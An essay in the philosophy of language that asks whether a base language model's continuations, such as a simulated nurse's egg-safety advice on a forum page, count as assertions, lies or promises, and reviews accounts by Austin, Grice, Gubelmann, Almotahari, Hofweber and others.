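A base model favours some authors over others even when nobody has added characters to its training text. If more of that text is by nurses than by trolls, the model will write as a nurse more often. The simulator theorist claims only that the model favours no author more than the page and the training text warrant. Minder and colleagues' commentator tests this claim because it appears on 50 million pages, far more than any ordinary forum member has written on.

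They describe pretraining as installing the commentator "among a multitude of other personas", and two details of the experiment support this. First, they did not train the model to predict the marker. The model learned what the commentator writes after the marker, but training did not reward it for introducing the commentator. In the mixture formula, the commentator's weight is close to 1 after the marker and should be close to 0 on an ordinary page. Second, the model kept learning to predict the documents themselves, including harmful ones, so it still had to model the troll.

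The improvement on the moral dilemmas also depended on writing the post-training examples in the commentator's manner. With ordinary example answers, most of the improvement disappeared. Minder and colleagues call training on examples in the commentator's manner *persona binding*, because it attaches the assistant to a character the model already knows. If the commentator's values had become the network's own, the assistant should have shown them without binding.

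The commentator is therefore a recurring character who adds remarks to one document in ten, not a narrator of them all. It has a steadier character than marigold72, and in a text with the marker it is the obvious candidate for who "I" is. It would be the network's own voice only if its values spread to pages without the marker, making the nurse more careful about eggs and the troll less inclined to lie. Training on so many comments could conceivably have this effect, since the same parameters produce every character. Minder and colleagues tested for the commentator's values only after post-training, so their results don't show whether the base model's forum threads became more truthful.

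## Whether a continuation can assert, promise or lie

A reader who sees the troll give bad advice about eggs on purpose will say that he is lying. Lying is a *speech act*, something people do in saying something, and so are asserting, warning and promising. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* summarizes, called such acts *illocutionary*. He distinguished them from the *locutionary* act of producing words with a certain meaning, and from *perlocutionary* acts, such as frightening somebody, which depend on how the hearer reacts.

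The nurse's line could reassure a reader even if nobody had asserted it, so its effect doesn't show that it is an assertion. Its meaning doesn't show this either. As Gottlob Frege pointed out, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" uses the words "it is raining" with their ordinary meaning, but doesn't assert that it is raining. Williams and Bayne give the example of someone who names the capital of Chad to test a microphone, which isn't an assertion either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the nurse's line has no literal meaning, so on their view there is nothing to assert. Anyone who thinks the line is meaningful still has to explain what would make it an assertion.

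### What an assertion requires

On Grice's account, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognizes that intention. This seems to require a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and want. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that a theory of mind is a theory about causes, that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, and that they therefore can't perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne, more cautiously, describe current models' ability to reason about other minds as brittle at best, but they also cite evidence that adults often talk without much reasoning of this kind. "I'm a nurse, and you're fine for three weeks" would meet Grice's requirement only if something wanted the asker to relax because he saw that a nurse was telling him to. Researchers have found beliefs,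 sentiments and rhymes represented in networks, but these aren't intentions of that kind.

On other accounts, an asserter takes on a commitment to defend what it said, and to withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that assertion is a social practice with norms, so an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Williams and Bayne list three conditions for this: hearers must keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the need for the third condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a bad reading. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

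A human marigold72 would meet all three conditions, since she would presumably mind if the forum stopped trusting her. Readers could also keep a record of how often the nurses a base model writes are right, but their complaints wouldn't change the model's parameters, so it fails both the second and third conditions. (Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may meet the second, because human ratings shape their behaviour in post-training.) A moderator in the thread might rebuke marigold72, and her next post might be humbler, but the same model would have written the rebuke, and nobody would be worse off for it.

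A third group of accounts relies on the idea that assertion aims at truth. Butlin and Viebahn separately require a version of this, that an asserter's outputs have a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. They argue that purely pretrained models fail this requirement, while models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but aren't open to sanction. If the nurse's line is the kind of thing forum members write, it did what a base model's output is supposed to do, even if it makes the asker ill.

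### Lies and promises on the egg page

To lie is to assert something you believe is false. Austin treated insincerity as an abuse of a speech act that is still performed, so a liar still makes an assertion. Suppose a network's continuation includes advice that some eggs are safe to eat, and the eggs are bad. If the network can't assert, it hasn't lied, however wrong the advice is.

Marigold72 may still have lied in the fiction. She could be honestly mistaken about the three weeks, but people are rarely mistaken about whether they are nurses. She lied about her job only if she is not a nurse in the story, and so far the only evidence is her own word. Suppose an engineer again continues the saved page in two ways. In one version, marigold72 complains about her night shift on the ward. In the other, she admits that she sells shoes and only wanted people to listen to her. "I'm a nurse" is honest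 in the first version and a lie in the second, although the network was in the same state when it produced the words.

When a human impostor confesses, she reveals that she lied, but marigold72's confession seems to *make* her earlier post a lie. A fictionalist can accept this, since readers often have to revise what they imagined about a character. A realist will find it harder to accept, because the post was a lie only if marigold72 already knew, when she wrote it, that she wasn't a nurse. The text at that point might already have favoured an impostor, but if it fitted a real nurse equally well, there was no such knowledge. An engineer who posts the line as her own, knowing that she isn't a nurse, has lied.

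Suppose marigold72 adds, "I promise I'll check back tomorrow." Austin put promising among the *commissives*, acts that commit the speaker to doing something. Someone who promises without intending to keep her word has still promised, so the lack of an intention alone doesn't show that there is no promise here. But a promise must also commit someone, and the network can't check back on anyone, because it runs only when software runs it.

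If the software continues the thread, it may well produce a post from marigold72 dated the next day, because people who make such promises often keep them. Her promise is therefore some evidence about the rest of the page. But the software could produce that post half a second later, which would keep the promise only in the fiction. If the page ends before the post appears, the asker has nobody to hold responsible.

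### Whether the network has purposes of its own

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann would deny that the network can perform these acts even in a weak sense. He argued in 2024 that a speaker must be able to perform speech acts, which are actions and therefore require intentions. In his view, language models have no intentions, so they are not speakers. He meant this to cover language models of the current type in general, including GPT-3 and translation systems, so it applies to base models too.

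Gubelmann supports the claim about intentions with a test. Suppose ChatGPT gives deer-hunting advice so bad that nobody who follows it will ever catch a deer. If a person had given this advice, we could ask whether she had made a mistake or wanted to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks that with ChatGPT we can sensibly ask only whether the system malfunctioned. For ChatGPT to have the goal of protecting deer, he argues, it would have to have set that goal for itself. He draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch has the purpose its maker gave it, while even a bacterium works to keep itself alive without anyone having assigned it that goal.

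This test is hard to apply to a base model. When the model writes the troll's bad advice, it isn't malfunctioning, since trolls do write such things, but that doesn't mean it wants anyone to fall ill. Gubelmann could answer that its only purpose, predicting text, came from its developers. His argument then depends on the claim that a speaker must set its own goals. That claim needs more support than the example of the bacterium gives it, because it isn't obvious why something must be able to keep itself alive to make an assertion. One possible reason, from Butlin and Viebahn, is that something without interests has nothing to lose when people stop believing it.

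Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to avoid disputes about whether models have beliefs and intentions. He reserves the word "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes well. In such a conversation, the speaker has what he calls *discursive respect* for the hearer, which means she gives proper weight to what the hearer is trying to find out and acts accordingly. People who cooperate in this way owe each other this respect. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then wish him luck and leave as he begins to explain, you have failed to show him the respect you owe him as a partner in conversation.

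Almotahari argues that a chatbot can't assert anything because it has no discursive respect for us. If it did, we would owe it the same in return, but we don't, since closing the browser tab while it is still answering doesn't wrong it. Without discursive respect it can't speak cooperatively, and asserting requires the ability to do so. Liars, on his account, have this ability and misuse it.

Almotahari's argument depends heavily on whether respect must always be mutual. He makes an exception for adults talking to very young children, because the adult puts in most of the effort and it isn't unfair for the child to give less back. A chatbot also puts in most of the effort in many exchanges, so perhaps it could respect its users even if they owed it nothing. Almotahari could reply that talk with small children isn't cooperative conversation in his sense, so a chatbot in the adult's position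 still wouldn't be asserting. That would preserve his conclusion, but he could no longer use our freedom to close the tab as evidence that the chatbot lacks respect for us.

Almotahari's examples are the chatbots GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. His conclusion is easier to accept for a base model, which has no settled disposition towards the person asking. It helps him when it writes as the nurse and harms him when it writes as the troll. But the argument from mutual obligation barely applies to the egg thread, because a reader who closes the page isn't leaving a conversation.

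Williams and Bayne write only about chatbots, and they think a plain yes and a plain no both leave something out. They give three reasons to think that chatbots assert: their output arguably functions in part to inform, they appear to switch between asserting, asking, warning and pretending, and they defend their claims when challenged and withdraw them if shown to be wrong. Against this, chatbots may lack the understanding, attitudes, grasp of other minds or relation to norms that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne argue that these objections mostly show that chatbots have such features only in part, so they call chatbots *proto-asserters* and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject such halfway cases because they think something either is a promise or an assertion or isn't.

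Even if proto-assertion exists, a base model has a weaker claim to it. The first reason mostly fails for a base model, since Williams and Bayne trace the function of being informative to post-training. The egg thread contains questions and warnings, and marigold72 may defend her advice if someone challenges it. But the same network would also write a troll who contradicts himself and never takes anything back, so these habits belong to some of the characters and not to the network. The network also has no job on a ward to report, unlike the toddler, who is reporting her own day. The only candidate for a proto-asserter on the page is marigold72, and she qualifies only if the realist is right that she is more than a fiction.

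### Whether prediction aims at truth

Lying requires a belief to contradict, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that base models have none. They grant that states inside a network may represent the world, but point out that a representation isn't always a belief. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, and nothing is wrong with that, but if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false.

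1. Truth is part of the standard of correctness for a belief, so a false belief is defective however useful it may be.
2. The states of a purely pretrained model are supposed only to help it predict its training text.
3. A false state can do this well, and is then not defective.
4. So none of these states is a belief.

The conclusion holds even if the network builds a detailed and mostly accurate model of the world, because that accuracy is only a means of prediction. Hofweber and colleagues think further training could supply the missing goal if human raters reward truthful answers, though they acknowledge that raters can reward only what the raters believe is true. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might also supply the goal. So might training text that developers choose because it is true, but not text that merely happens to be true.

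Accurate information often improves prediction as well. A network will better predict the storage tables on food safety websites if it has the right figures. Williams and Bayne describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

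But the training text also includes writing by people who are mistaken. Suppose that eggs keep for five weeks, but of the cooking forum members who give a figure, 70 per cent write "three" and 30 per cent write "five". The average penalty on these posts is again lowest, at about 0.61, for a network that matches the proportions. It is about 2.11 for a network that puts 95 per cent of its probability on the correct figure. So training rewards the correct figure on the safety website and the common mistake on the forum. The network may do best by storing both the correct figure and who tends to get it wrong.

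Hofweber and colleagues would say that even the stored figure isn't a belief, because it is there only to improve predictions. By that reasoning, humans would have no beliefs either, since natural selection favoured our capacity for belief because it helped our ancestors survive and have children. Yet a false human belief is defective even if it is useful. A heart has the function of pumping blood, although pumping is a means of staying alive. In the same way, a state inside the network might have the function of being right about eggs, although being right is a means of predicting text. If so, base models may contain something closer to belief than Hofweber and colleagues allow.

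The objection doesn't show that the nurse's line is an assertion, though. If marigold72 is the sort of person who would write "three", the network is supposed to write "three", even if it has stored a different figure. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement applies to a system's output, so a base model can fail it even if some of its internal states aim at truth.

A network that stores "five" and writes "three" may look like a liar, but a novelist who knows how long eggs keep can write the same line without lying. It would also be hard to catch a base model in a lie using the measure of belief that Hofweber and colleagues propose. They add up the probabilities of all the replies that say yes when someone asks whether $p$ is the case, and call the total $as(p)$. The total for replies that say no is $ds(p)$. The strength of the model's belief in $p$ is then

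$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether eggs keep for three weeks, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to yes, 0.1 to no, and 0.6 to other replies such as "Which eggs?" Hofweber and colleagues would count only yes and no, and so say the model believes with a strength of 0.75 that eggs keep that long. They call this *revealed* belief, and say their approach won't work for a model that has learned to lie, because it infers belief from the answers. With a base model, the result might also change if a different username came before the answer, in which case it would reflect the character more than the network.

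### A person types the other half

No real person is waiting for an answer in the egg thread, but a base model can also take part in a live exchange. Askell and others used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in 2021 to have the model complete the assistant's turn after a real person's message. Suppose a woman using such a system asks about her eggs and receives the reply, "I'm a nurse, and you're fine for three weeks." (The sample conversations make this unlikely, but they don't rule it out.) She types, "Even the cracked one?", and the next reply tells her to throw that one away.

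Austin thought an illocutionary act required *uptake*, meaning that the hearer notices the utterance and takes it in the right way. You haven't warned someone who didn't hear you. There is uptake here, and the woman's question affects what comes next, as it would in a conversation with a nurse. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) recommends an approach from communication research that allows machines to be active participants in communication as well as tools for it. He also stresses that users must help create the conditions for such an exchange to make sense, both for the model and for themselves.

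*LLMs as Function Approximators* (2024) likewise suggests that it has become useful to treat a model's output as a response to a stimulus, not just as a continuation of text. It attributes this to the growth of models and to techniques such as instruction tuning, so it supports the claim more for chatbots than for base models. But the fourteen conversations seem to have a similar effect while they remain in the context.

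The woman may also hold the system to what it told her. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that nobody else can properly take over a chatbot's responsibility towards the person it is talking to, so the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot. We can then either conclude that chatbots don't speak after all or broaden our idea of responsibility. The same choice arises for the live transcript, but anyone who broadens the idea has to explain how a base model could be responsible for anything.

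People can understand and answer words that nobody has said to them, which is one reason to deny that a continuation has a speaker. The woman on the island did this with the octopus's telegram, and Gubelmann makes the same point with a tortoise that happens to trace good advice in the sand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an assertion without uptake, in which Bill says that the station is closed, not realizing that Lisa has left the room. He has asserted it but has not told her. A hearer's understanding therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for assertion, although telling and warning do require it.

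The stronger reason is that the network's state depends only on the text so far. Suppose an engineer lets the model write both sides of the conversation, and it produces "Even the cracked one?" for the user. The context is then the same as when the woman typed those words, so the network is in the same state. In the live version, the model stops after the assistant's turn and waits for her reply, but separate software handles this, not the network. So if the network intended to reassure a real person in the live version, it would have the same intention when no one is there.

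A defender of the live case can accept this and say that the difference lies outside the network. A signature on a cheque can move money while the same signature on a notepad does nothing, even if the hand moved the same way both times. But the cheque works because there is a banking system and an account holder who has to pay, so we would need to find something comparable in the circumstances surrounding the transcript.

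A similar point applies to the accounts that rely on truth. Whoever wrote the fourteen conversations chose them to get helpful and accurate answers, and offered the result to people with questions. This may give the whole arrangement a descriptive function that the network lacks. Hofweber and colleagues allow for a similar effect when developers select training text for its truth. The live reply is therefore closer to an assertion than the line in the egg thread is.

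Much less of what the commitment accounts require is present. If the woman complains, the model may produce an apology, but the next conversation will begin from the same fourteen examples, without her complaint. There would be someone to sanction only if a person or company took responsibility for the system's answers. Adding a hearer makes no difference on Grice's account, because it doesn't give the network an intention.

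However, when there is a hearer, someone can be deceived. If the operator lets the woman believe that a nurse may be answering, the operator has deceived her, even though nobody chose the words "I'm a nurse". If she knows she is typing to a base model and trusts the reply anyway, she may form a false belief about her eggs, but nobody has lied to her.
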